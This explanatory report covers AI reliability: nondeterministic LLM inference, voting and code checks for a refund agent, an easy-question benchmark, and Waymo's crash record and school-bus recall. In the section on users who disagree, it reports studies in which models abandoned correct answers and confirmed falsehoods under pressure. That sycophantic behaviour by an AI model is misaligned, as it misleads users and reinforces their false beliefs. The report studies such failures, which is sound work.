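Computers store most fractional numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab,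 describes adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and getting 102 different totals.

Language models add up many numbers for every token, usually on graphics chips (GPUs) with many processors working at once. Some GPU operations add the processors' results in whatever order they arrive, which can change from run to run. This changing order was a common explanation for varying outputs, but Thinking Machines Lab found that computing the next token typically involves none of these operations. When its researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, they got exactly the same result every time.

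The same input gives different outputs mainly because the number of other requests on the server varies. To save time, a server processes many requests together in a batch, and its software picks the fastest way to do the sums for that batch size. With a large batch, each processor can do whole sums. With a small one, some processors would sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several of them and then combines the partial totals. Grouping the same numbers differently changes the rounding.

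Nothing from one customer's request leaks into another's. If the server received exactly the same requests at the same moments, it would give the same outputs. But the customer with the faulty kettle can't control how many other people are using the server when she asks for her refund, so the variation looks random to her.

Besides batch size, outputs can also depend on how a server divides up the text. Servers store intermediate results for text they have already processed, and they may handle a long text in pieces. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a server that reads 100 tokens in one pass and then generates 50 more one at a time. The server groups the sums differently than it would if it read all 150 at once.

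### One prompt, 1,000 times

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, with the temperature at zero and 1,000 tokens per reply. The model gave 80 different replies. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two replies picked at random would match less than 8 percent of the time.

All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New York City". The replies must have split again later, since one split produces only two versions.

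The company then replaced the relevant GPU code with batch-invariant versions, which add the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of batch size. With this change, all 1,000 replies were identical.

The repair made the server slower. The researchers measured the slowdown on a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, by timing 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each. The ordinary software took 26 seconds and the first deterministic version took 55. Improving one component cut the time to 42 seconds, about 62 percent longer than the ordinary software took.

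Removing the suspected source of variation removed all of the variation, which is convincing evidence that it was the cause. The experiment provides little evidence about reliability, though, because it used only one prompt and both descriptions of Feynman's birthplace are true.

### From one token to a different outcome

Rounding errors are tiny, so at temperature zero they change which token the model picks only when two candidates are almost tied. If "approve" has a probability of 0.5001 and "refuse" 0.4999, a rounding error can reverse the decision, but it can't if "approve" has 0.9. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that when the temperature is above zero, numerical variation has a negligible effect on probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant one on those between 0.2 and 0.8.

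Near-ties are uncommon, but a reply of several hundred tokens has many chances to contain one. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests through an 8-billion-parameter Llama model one at a time, then again on a busy server. In most of the replies they plotted, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some replies matched for all 512. After the first difference, the two versions usually diverged almost immediately, because later tokens depend on earlier ones.

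The consequences can be larger for an agent, because its software turns some of the tokens into actions. The refund agent might look up the order in one run and escalate the case to a member of staff in another. In the first run, it then has the purchase date and can apply the 30-day rule, but in the second it may never see the date. Hydari and Iqbal point out that external conditions can also differ between runs, since a database may have changed or a tool may time out. To replay such a run, an engineer needs a record of what every tool returned as well as the seed.

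Most differences in wording do not change whether an answer is correct. Xin and colleagues gave two models 1,319 school maths problems at temperature zero, under three levels of server traffic.

| Model | Problems where the text changed | Problems where the answer changed | Accuracy across traffic levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 (60%) | 33 (2.5%) | 93.7 to 94.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 (37%) | 16 (1.2%) | 94.6 to 94.9% |

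The text changed at least 20 times as often as the answer. Accuracy hardly moved, because about as many answers became right as became wrong, but that doesn't help a person whose answer changed. If the same rates applied to a shop that handles 1,000 requests a day, between 12 and 25 decisions a day would depend on how busy the server was. The share could well be higher for agents, which take many more steps than a maths problem needs and can't always undo them.

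These effects are too small to explain much of the difference in benchmark scores. *Beyond Reproducibility* concludes that score differences between models are more likely to come from the models' underlying probabilities, or from the length of their replies, than from numerical variation. Most of the inconsistency that Rabanser and colleagues measured in agents probably also comes from something other than numerical variation, at least where they could not set the temperature to zero.

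### Deterministic modes and what they cost

Before the end of September 2025, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a popular open-source program for running language models on servers. In 50 trials of one test, the ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode always produced only one. The deterministic mode was 34 percent slower on average, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. vLLM, a rival program, now also has a batch-invariant mode.

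Deterministic modes do not always produce identical results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) varied the batch size, the way the server divided the prompt and its use of stored results, then checked whether the model's raw scores stayed the same to the last bit. On a Llama model, three of the four deterministic set-ups tested in vLLM and SGLang passed every comparison. On a small Gemma model, all four failed some comparisons of every type, though many of the mismatches may have been too small to change any text. Qin and colleagues also built a server program, Vosti, with a computer-checked proof that its outputs do not depend on such conditions. It passed all 5,488 comparisons but is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

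On a server that handles mixed traffic, one request that needs a deterministic output can slow down the others. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together in SGLang and got 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower code, and the speed fell to 415 tokens per second.

Their own system, LLM-42, lets the server generate text the usual fast way. For requests that need determinism, it then recomputes short stretches of text in a fixed order. If a token differs, it discards everything from that point and continues from the last match. More than half of the requests never needed a correction. *CoRun* (2026) describes a simpler method that pads batches to a fixed size so that the software always does the sums the same way. This method processed 15 to 324 percent more text in a given time than batch-invariant code.

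Xin and colleagues found that much of the fast GPU code is already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary because the software switches between different pieces of that code as traffic changes. Their system fixes those choices in advance. It took 4 to 17 percent more time per token than an ordinary server, while existing deterministic modes took 1.7 to 10.3 times as long as normal, with the longest times on overloaded servers. Determinism therefore slows models down much less than it did a little over a year ago, at least for people who run their own. Outputs still match only when the model, hardware and settings are the same.

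Companies that rent a model get much weaker assurances. OpenAI introduced a seed setting in 2023 but promised only a "best effort" and said outputs would "mostly" be identical. Microsoft warns that variation is not uncommon even when the seed and the reported server configuration match, and that longer outputs vary more. According to a user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, OpenAI has since marked the setting as deprecated in one of its programming interfaces and left it out of a newer one.

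Developers are also losing control over temperature. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells developers to remove the temperature, top-p and top-k settings from their requests, and Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* states that the model ignores custom values. Anthropic tells developers to omit the same settings for Claude Fable 5.2, and some values produce an error. A shop that builds its refund agent on one of these models can't turn sampling off, so it has to handle the variation another way.

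### Fixed seeds and majority votes

A fixed seed, where a provider offers one, makes the random draws repeat but doesn't improve them. Suppose a single draw settles the kettle request and the model gives "approve" a probability of 0.6. The model will then approve the refund every time with about 60 percent of seeds and refuse it every time with the rest, so the shop's choice of seed settles the outcome by chance.

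Majority voting uses the variation instead of suppressing it. With five runs and a 0.6 chance of being right in each, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

The table gives the same calculation for other cases, assuming that there are only two possible decisions and that the runs are independent.

| Chance that one run is right | Majority of 5 runs | Majority of 15 runs |
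|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.1% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 68% | 79% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% |
| 20% | 6% | 0.4% |

Taking a majority vote over a model's repeated answers to the same request makes a correct decision more likely if the model is usually right about that request, and less likely if it is usually wrong. With a very large number of votes, the outcome is the same as always taking the model's more likely decision.

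Voting can therefore make an agent look much more dependable without making it more accurate. Suppose the agent has an 80 percent chance of being right on half of a shop's difficult claims and a 20 percent chance on the other half. A single run is right half the time. A majority vote of five runs is right on 94 percent of the first group and 6 percent of the second. Overall accuracy is still 50 percent, but outcome consistency rises from 0.36 to 0.78.

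The 50 percent threshold applies only to decisions with two options. If a maths problem has many possible wrong answers, a correct answer that appears in 40 percent of runs can still win easily, provided the wrong answers are spread out. Voting multiplies the cost, and the shop has to hold the vote before the agent acts, since five runs with access to the payment system could send five refunds. Voting doesn't help in a deterministic mode, because all the votes are identical.

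### Training for consistency

Developers could also try to train a model to respond consistently, for example by generating several replies to each request and rewarding the model when they agree. If the reward depends only on agreement, this method has the same flaw as voting, and an agent that refused every claim would earn a perfect score. To avoid this, the reward must depend on whether the decisions are correct, so developers need to know the correct decision for each training example.

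Deterministic arithmetic can help a model learn through reinforcement learning, in which one program generates the model's answers and another adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The two programs often round differently, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same answer, which introduces errors into the adjustments. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, the model's rewards collapsed partway through training. Training ran smoothly when the researchers either added a statistical correction or made the two programs' arithmetic identical.

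Xin and colleagues found something similar with a small model and a training recipe already known to be unstable. With ordinary software, the model's success rate on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, fell from 29.2 to 8.5 percent. With matching arithmetic, training remained stable. The benefit is indirect because the model still learns whatever the reward measures.

### Checking with ordinary code

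The remaining remedy is to have a conventional program check the agent's decision before it takes effect. For a refund, the program can check that the purchase is within the 30-day limit, that the amount does not exceed the price paid, and that nobody has already refunded the order. It applies the same rules every time, however the agent worded its reasoning.

A check helps most when the agent can try again after failing it. For example, an agent might decide a claim correctly in only 40 percent of runs. If the program catches every wrong decision and the agent gets up to five independent tries, it has a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of reaching the right decision, compared with 32 percent for a majority vote among five runs. Because checking depends on a rule outside the model, it can lead to the right answer even on a request that the model usually gets wrong.

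Few checks catch every error. If the program misses one wrong decision in ten and the agent retries until a decision passes, the final decision on this claim will be right 87 percent of the time. The retries also have to differ, so an agent in a deterministic mode needs to be told what was wrong or it will repeat its mistake.

The main limitation is that someone has to be able to write the rule down. Code can count the days since a purchase, but it can't easily tell from a customer's description whether the kettle was faulty or she dropped it. A sensible division is to let code decide whatever it can, use the language model for the rest, and send doubtful cases to a person.

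### Errors that repeat

Determinism is most useful after something has gone wrong. If the agent refuses a valid claim and the engineers can reproduce the refusal exactly, they can change one line of its instructions and see whether that line was responsible. Without determinism, a second run might approve the claim by chance. The vLLM project lists debugging and testing among the main uses of its batch-invariant mode. Determinism also helps auditors, since Xin and colleagues note that anyone with the same model, hardware and settings could rerun a request and check the output bit for bit, although a shop that rents its model loses this option once the provider changes something.

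Determinism does not make the answers correct. In the maths tests, SGLang's deterministic mode scored 93.6 percent with the Qwen model and 94.7 percent with the Llama model, about the same as the ordinary mode. Qin and colleagues point out that a server that computed the wrong tokens every time would still meet their definition of determinism.

Determinism can even hide a weakness from testers. An agent that always takes the most likely token will approve the kettle refund in all five test runs whether the probability of "approve" is 0.99 or 0.51. Five sampled runs would give some hint of how close the decision was. Without sampling, the engineers see only approvals, even though the agent may refuse the next customer, who describes the same fault in slightly different words.

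## Tests with ordinary variation in the question

The shop's refund agent almost never receives the same request twice. One customer writes, "My kettle has stopped working and I'd like a refund." Another types "kettle dead after 2 wks, money back pls" and attaches a sideways photo of the receipt. A third puts her order number first and her complaint last. Engineers can't learn how the agent handles these differences by sending it one fixed request many times. The agent's expected conditions must include harmless changes in wording, layout and order, so a test of its reliability should too.

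### Where ordinary variation ends

Reliability concerns expected conditions and robustness concerns departures from them, so testers who vary a question need to know which they are measuring. The Princeton researchers counted accuracy on reworded tasks as robustness. But hurried customers make typos every day, so a shop should treat typos as an expected condition.

One way to tell ordinary variation from a different request is to ask whether a competent user, meaning someone who knows what the answer should depend on, would regard the two requests as the same. An experienced member of the shop's staff would treat the three kettle messages as one request, so an agent that approves two of them and refuses the third has failed in ordinary use. But if one customer bought her kettle 20 days ago and another bought hers 40 days ago, the agent should answer them differently, because the shop's limit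 is 30 days.

This criterion needs a second condition. A failure on a variation counts against reliability only when a competent user would see no relevant difference and the variation also occurs in the system's intended use. A bilingual member of staff would say that a Portuguese translation of the kettle request is the same request, but it fails the second condition if the shop serves only English speakers. A message padded with random characters to confuse the model also fails that condition, so both belong in a robustness test.

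Some cases remain debatable. "Is my kettle covered?" and "My kettle isn't covered, is it?" call for the same answer, although the second shows what the customer expects to hear. A good employee would answer both the same way, so it seems fair to expect that of the agent.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent test of this kind, a Google DeepMind benchmark of 544 easy prompts. The prompts are grouped in 136 families of four and cover 20 elementary skills; 316 combine text with an image and 228 are text only. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

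The researchers began with posts on X and Reddit in which people showed elementary mistakes by newly released models. They used these and other sources to assemble 500 trial prompts, which they sorted into 23 narrow skills. Then they wrote new prompts, called seeds, that models could not have seen before. Each seed had to test a single skill and produce at least one wrong answer when five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, tried it four times each. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was easy to explain, that people could solve it without special knowledge, and that a leading model would look absurd if it failed. In all, 321 seeds met these requirements, and fewer than half of them appear in the final exam.

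*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed in the final set correctly. The other three prompts in each family change the seed's wording, objects or layout but keep its logic. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, running each prompt six times without web search, code or standing instructions.

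Some of these variations go beyond the criterion above. A question about mugs and a question about bowls are different requests, even if both require counting. In the shop, a closer parallel would be a claim for a kettle and a claim for a toaster under a policy that treats both the same. A family score therefore reflects how consistently a model applies a skill as well as how it handles rewording.

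### How the family scores work

The main score is family pass^4, the chance that a model gets all 16 answers in a family right, with four attempts at each of the four prompts. It extends the pass^k that Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench. Under their counting method, a prompt with c right answers out of six scores C(c, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(6, 4) is 15. Multiplying the scores for the four prompts gives the family's score:

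family pass^4 = [C(c₁, 4) × C(c₂, 4) × C(c₃, 4) × C(c₄, 4)] / 15⁴

The model's overall score is the average over the 136 families. The best published score, 92.4 percent, does not correspond to a whole number of families, which is consistent with this kind of fractional credit.

| Right answers out of six | Credit for that prompt |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.07 |
| 3 or fewer | 0 |

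A single wrong answer among the 24 in a family therefore costs the model two thirds of its credit for that family.

Family pass@4 is the lenient counterpart to family pass^4. A model gets full credit on one prompt if three of its six answers are right, because any four of the six then include at least one right answer. Faisal describes the family version as solving a family at least once. That could mean one right answer to each of the four prompts or only one in the whole family, but either standard is easy to meet. The top five models scored 100 percent on family pass@4, and even the model with the lowest family pass^4 scored at least 98.5 percent.

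The same five models answered between 96 and 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single try, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8 percent on single tries and 92.4 percent on families. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5 percent on families, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7 percent, and the weakest model scored 18.6 percent. The difference between family pass@4 and family pass^4, which Kelly and colleagues call the Family Reliability Gap, ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

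Much of the drop from single-try scores to family scores occurs because 16 right answers in a row are harder to get than one. If every answer from GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8 percent chance of being right, it would complete about 70 percent of families. It completed 92.4 percent, so its errors must be concentrated in a few families. The same is true of the top five as a group, whose single-try scores would give family scores between 52 and 72 percent if their errors were spread at random. Concentrated errors are easier to manage, provided someone can work out what the difficult families have in common.

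A family score below 100 percent does not show that a model is less consistent than a person, because people also make mistakes on these questions. According to Faisal, the human raters averaged 90.8 percent on one attempt, lower than any of the top five models. A person with that accuracy whose mistakes were random would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21 percent of the time. Human mistakes are probably bunched too, and some may reflect ambiguous questions or bored raters, so the real figure would be higher.

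With only 136 families, small differences between models mean little. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the researchers estimated the uncertainty by drawing whole families at random 10,000 times and recalculating the score. Drawing whole families avoids counting four related prompts as four separate pieces of evidence. By a rough calculation, GPT-6.2 Astra's margin of error is about four percentage points either way. Its lead over Gemini 4 Carbon is well outside that margin, but a lead of a point or two over another model would not be.

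### Mistakes about pictures

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31 percent of all wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23 percent. Many perception errors are to be expected, since 58 percent of prompts include images. But if these errors occur only on prompts with images, those prompts produced wrong answers at about twice the rate of text prompts, or more.

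Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text and symbols. Many models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them write more. This helps with a sum or a rule for rearranging letters because the model can check each step in the text. A likely reason it helps less with images is that the model reasons from what it has already taken from the image. If it has detected only four of five mugs, reasoning longer about those four won't correct the count.

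The sideways photo of a receipt may therefore be riskier for the refund agent than the typos. The shop could reduce the risk by asking customers to type the purchase date or by looking it up in the order database.

The results apply to models working alone on one question at a time. A model might do better in a product that lets it enlarge part of an image or count with a program, while an agent that takes many steps might do worse. Rojas (2026) also points out in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that scores depend on how much computing each model uses per answer, so the ranking could change when companies adjust that setting.

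### Easy questions chosen because models fail them

The scores don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers excluded any question that all five models on their panel answered correctly four times out of four. Suppose people ask a model 10,000 easy questions, and it always gets 9,900 right but fails half the time on the other 100. Its failure rate in ordinary use is 0.5 percent, but it would be 50 percent on an exam made up only of those 100 questions.

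The real filter was less strict, since one error by one model was enough, but it still heavily favoured difficult questions. If each panel model has a 10 percent chance of failing a question on any try, the chance of at least one error in the 20 tries is about 88 percent. At a 1 percent failure rate it is 18 percent, and at 0.1 percent it is 2 percent. So the exam contains few questions that models almost always get right, which may well be most of what people ask.

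Humanity's Last Exam, the exam's namesake, has the same feature in a stronger form. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions, and the organisers rejected every question that a leading model could answer at the time. University of Sydney (2026) explains that this is why the first results were so low, with GPT-4o scoring 2.7 percent when models were scoring above 90 percent on other popular tests.

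So the scores are not everyday failure rates. The best model fails about one in thirteen families, each of which requires 16 right answers, though Rojas describes the figure as the share of easy questions that still trip up the model on repeated tries. On a single try, GPT-6.2 Astra gets about one prompt in 45 wrong, and the prompts come from a collection of known trouble spots. It probably fails much less often on the easy questions that people actually ask, but the exam doesn't measure that rate.

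The choice of panel may also have affected the ranking. Four of the five panel models came from Google or Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. If new models share weaknesses with their predecessors, the filter would have collected more questions that are hard for Google's and Anthropic's current models than for OpenAI's. This could explain some of OpenAI's lead, but measuring how much would require prompts chosen some other way.

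The exam is still good evidence that leading models fail some questions that most people find easy, and it shows developers which skills need work. Repeating it on later models would show whether those weaknesses are disappearing. Google DeepMind has published only 112 of the prompts and kept 432 private to prevent models from training on the answers. It is also running a public competition until December 15 for everyday questions that current models get wrong. Any winning questions added to future versions will have been selected in much the same way.

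A shop that wants to measure its own failure rate needs a different design. Its engineers could draw requests at random from the operational profile, have experienced staff write a few harmless variations of each, and run every version several times. The staff would apply the criterion directly by writing only variations that they regard as the same request. If 300 requests produced no failures in any version, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1 percent on the share of requests on which the agent fails such a test. Adding versions of each request would make the test harder to pass but would not increase the sample size of 300.

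### Do better models get worse at easy questions?

Researchers had noticed weaknesses on easy questions before this exam existed. In 2024, Lexin Zhou and colleagues published a study in *Nature* that tested several generations of language models, up to GPT-4, on tasks such as addition and anagrams that ranged from very easy to very hard for people. Larger and more heavily trained models gave more correct answers overall, but they still made mistakes on easy tasks, even when they could do much harder ones. They also declined to answer less often than older models, so more of their failures were plausible wrong answers. The study became known for the claim that larger models are less reliable.

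That claim no longer holds as a general rule, because more capable models evidently can make fewer mistakes on easy questions. The two best models in Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, are among the newest, and both get more than 97 percent of the prompts right on a single try, although the researchers chose those prompts for their difficulty.

Stronger models do not always score higher. Gemini 4 Carbon, which Faisal calls Google's flagship, scored lower than Gemini 4 Neon. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, missed about a quarter of the family credit. A buyer who picks a model for its results on hard problems could therefore get one that is less dependable on simple ones.

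The more careful part of the 2024 finding was that there was no level of difficulty below which users could assume a model would be right. Kelly and colleagues' results support this for current models, since all 18 fail some easy prompts. But because of how the prompts were selected, the results don't show how common such failures are. Zhou and colleagues did not choose their tasks because models had failed them, so repeating their study with current models would give a better answer. It would also show whether current models are more likely to answer that they don't know, which a score based only on right answers can't measure.

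### Users who disagree

In a conversation, the user can vary the question after the system has answered it. Suppose the agent correctly tells a customer that she has 30 days to return her kettle, and she replies, "I'm sure it's only 14." She has given no new evidence, so a competent employee would treat the question as unchanged and repeat the answer. If she replied that she had bought the kettle in a clearance sale with its own rules, that would change the question, and the employee should check those rules. Customers often disagree with shops, so a reliable agent has to handle both replies.

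Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give way to a user's opinion. To measure it, researchers have to distinguish it from ignorance, because a model that accepts a false statement may not know that it is false. In an article for Stuff (2026), one group describes a three-stage method. A model first produces true and false statements about a film or book. In a separate conversation, it judges which are true. Then a user mentions one of the false ones in passing, for example as a favourite scene. Models sometimes accepted statements they had already identified as false, so ignorance can't explain those failures.

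How the user objects also affects whether a model keeps its answer. *Spatiotemporal Sycophancy* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about videos, compared a neutral "Are you sure?", an angry remark that did not deny the answer, and a flat denial. Gemini 3 Pro changed its answers less often than the other models, but still did so more often when the user flatly denied them. Testers who only ask "Are you sure?" may therefore underestimate how often models change their answers under pressure.

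The broadest of these studies concerns climate change. Researchers at University College London led it, and UNESCO published it in November 2026. The researchers examined 33 models and tested five of them in 13 widely spoken languages. Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, reports that the models explained established facts correctly 88 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the test, but correctly judged whether evidence supported or refuted a claim only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

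When users disputed correct statements, accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. A model that started at 90 percent would fall to between 55 and 59 percent, losing more than a third of its correct answers. After repeated prompting, every model switched from correct answers to confirming false statements, including that carbon dioxide is not the main cause of climate change.

The models also did worse in languages with less text online. A small English shop may not expect its system to handle Portuguese, but a source of climate information for the general public can't exclude most of the world's languages, so differences in its performance between languages are a matter of reliability.

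Repeated prompting is harder to classify. One or two objections are part of ordinary conversation, but a user who keeps pressing until the model confirms a falsehood is closer to someone probing for weaknesses, and a failure at that point is better evidence about robustness than about reliability. The drop of 31 to 35 points is the more relevant figure for ordinary use if it came from mild disagreement, and less so if the users were already pressing hard.

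Either way, the figure applies only when a user disputes a correct answer, so it is not the share of all conversations that go wrong. If one customer in 20 disputed a correct answer, and the refund agent gave way a third of the time, it would abandon a correct answer in about 1.7 percent of its conversations. The damage could be greater for climate information, because people who already hold a false belief are the most likely to argue and would have that belief confirmed when the system gave way.

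A University of Arizona team tested seven models in long conversations to see how readily they repeated false statements, gave in to argument and corrected their own errors. The team published the results in *Scientific Reports*. According to University of Arizona News' *Study*, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm misinformation after a user had repeated it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. All seven were more vulnerable on obscure topics. The team suggests that models resist better on subjects where they have had more training data.

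Some models also accepted a false statement, rejected it and then accepted it again within one conversation, which the team calls "reverberation". Marvin Slepian, the cardiologist who led the study, warns that someone using such a model for a critical decision might act or not act purely by chance, depending on which answer came last. A test that records only the first or only the final reply would miss this.

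DeepSeek-R1 appeared to be the most persuadable model in the Arizona results, but mainly because it tended to reply sarcastically to argumentative users, and the researchers could not reliably interpret its replies. Such replies are a flaw in an adviser, but they do not show that the model was persuaded.

Four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, also corrected their errors every time they got a second chance. Whether this makes them more reliable depends on how often they also abandon correct answers when challenged. Suppose two agents each decide 80 of 100 yes-or-no claims correctly, and a customer then challenges every decision. An agent that always reverses itself would correct all 20 of its errors, a perfect correction rate, but it would also reverse its 80 correct decisions and end up with only 20 right. An agent that never changes its answer would correct no errors and still have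 80 right. A fair test has to challenge both right and wrong answers and report how often the model changes each.

All seven models are also old. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and even DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025, so their ranking is little help to anyone choosing a model today. Slepian says the same characteristics remained unfixed over the study's three years. The UNESCO report partly supports him, since its researchers found the same weakness in a much larger group of models.

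Longer conversations may create problems that a single objection does not. *Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems*, a pilot study by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, simulated nine users who each held three 12-turn conversations with a chatbot under different safeguards. Unsupported assumptions can build up as each reply treats the earlier ones as settled. With only 27 conversations, all with simulated users and scored by other language models, the pilot cannot show how common this is, but it gives the shop a reason to test whole conversations. An agent might resist a customer's first claim that a manager had promised her a refund, but by her sixth message be discussing when the money will arrive.

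## Records of AI systems in everyday use

The tests in the last three sections used inputs that researchers had chosen. Once a system is in service, the public supplies the inputs, and a failure may cause a crash or leave an illness untreated. Records of such failures are evidence of how systems perform in real conditions, but they are easy to misread without knowing what they count, how much the system was used, and what the results are being compared with.

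### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes its crash rates and the underlying data. According to Waymo, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 82 percent fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer that caused serious injury or death.

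The 95 percent figure depends on very few events. Waymo's rates imply about three serious crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. A count that small can vary considerably by chance, so the true reduction could plausibly be from about 85 to 99 percent. The count of crashes with any injury is much larger, at roughly 180, which allows a comparison between cities.

| Location | Million miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
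|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's rate in its worst city is less than twice its rate in its best, while the human benchmark varies more than threefold across cities. The percentages in the last column therefore differ largely because of the benchmark, so it matters how Waymo builds it.

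Waymo calculates a crash rate for human drivers from police crash records and official estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its own cars have driven relatively little. It counts the vehicles that crashed rather than the crashes. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so dividing the number of crashes by total mileage would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

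Waymo also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, estimates that 32 percent of them never reach the police, while Waymo has to report all of its own. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo also gives more weight to human crash rates in the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, since crowded districts tend to be more dangerous.

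Waymo can't adjust its comparison for higher crash rates late at night because the human mileage figures are annual averages. The human benchmark also includes drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones. This is appropriate for judging the taxis' effect on current road safety, but a sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not yet driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison.

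The reduction also varies by crash type. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the benchmark predicts, but only 48 percent fewer front-to-rear injury crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo does not publish who was at fault, so its summary figures do not show how often its car was in front.

### An outside check

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes an independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. The researchers took the crash reports that driverless-car companies sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes. They judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes, 22 percent met that standard, and 64 of those involved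 a Waymo car with no human driver.

Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers in the same places, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own. Since the institute has no stake in Waymo and set its own threshold, the agreement is good evidence that the advantage is real and not a product of the company's benchmark.

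The two analyses disagree about individual cities. The institute found a 76 percent reduction in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco, while Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The institute's city figures include crashes that only damaged property, and they end in 2024. Waymo also gives extra weight to busy districts, which may raise its benchmark in a dense city. In Austin, the institute found a rate 4 percent higher than the human rate, but the sample was small.

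Where the cars drive also affects injury rates, because slower crashes injure fewer people. TechSpot reports that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Nearly half of Waymo's miles were also driven without a passenger, when a crash could not hurt anyone inside the car. Waymo responds that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that set off an airbag also fell, by 82 percent.

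In both analyses, Waymo combines data from many versions of its software because dividing the miles among versions would leave too few crashes in each group to compare. As a result, neither analysis can show whether a particular update made the cars worse.

### Stopping for school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, and must wait until the bus driver turns off the lights and retracts the arm. School buses run on the same streets at the same hours every school day, so for a taxi company they are as ordinary a condition as traffic lights.

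On August 20, 2025, Waymo released an update that changed how its software predicts what other road users will do. According to Waymo's later recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software already had a feature to stop the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking it, and the car then drove on while the bus was still showing its signals.

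Avoiding obstruction is reasonable, and the old feature had not caused this problem before it received the new predictions. Tests of either component alone could easily have missed the problem, which became apparent only when someone saw, or a camera recorded, a car encountering a bus.

NHTSA opened its first investigation on October 17. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites a single media report from Atlanta of a Waymo car that stopped, then steered around the front of a school bus and along its left side while children were getting off. The agency noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already occurred.

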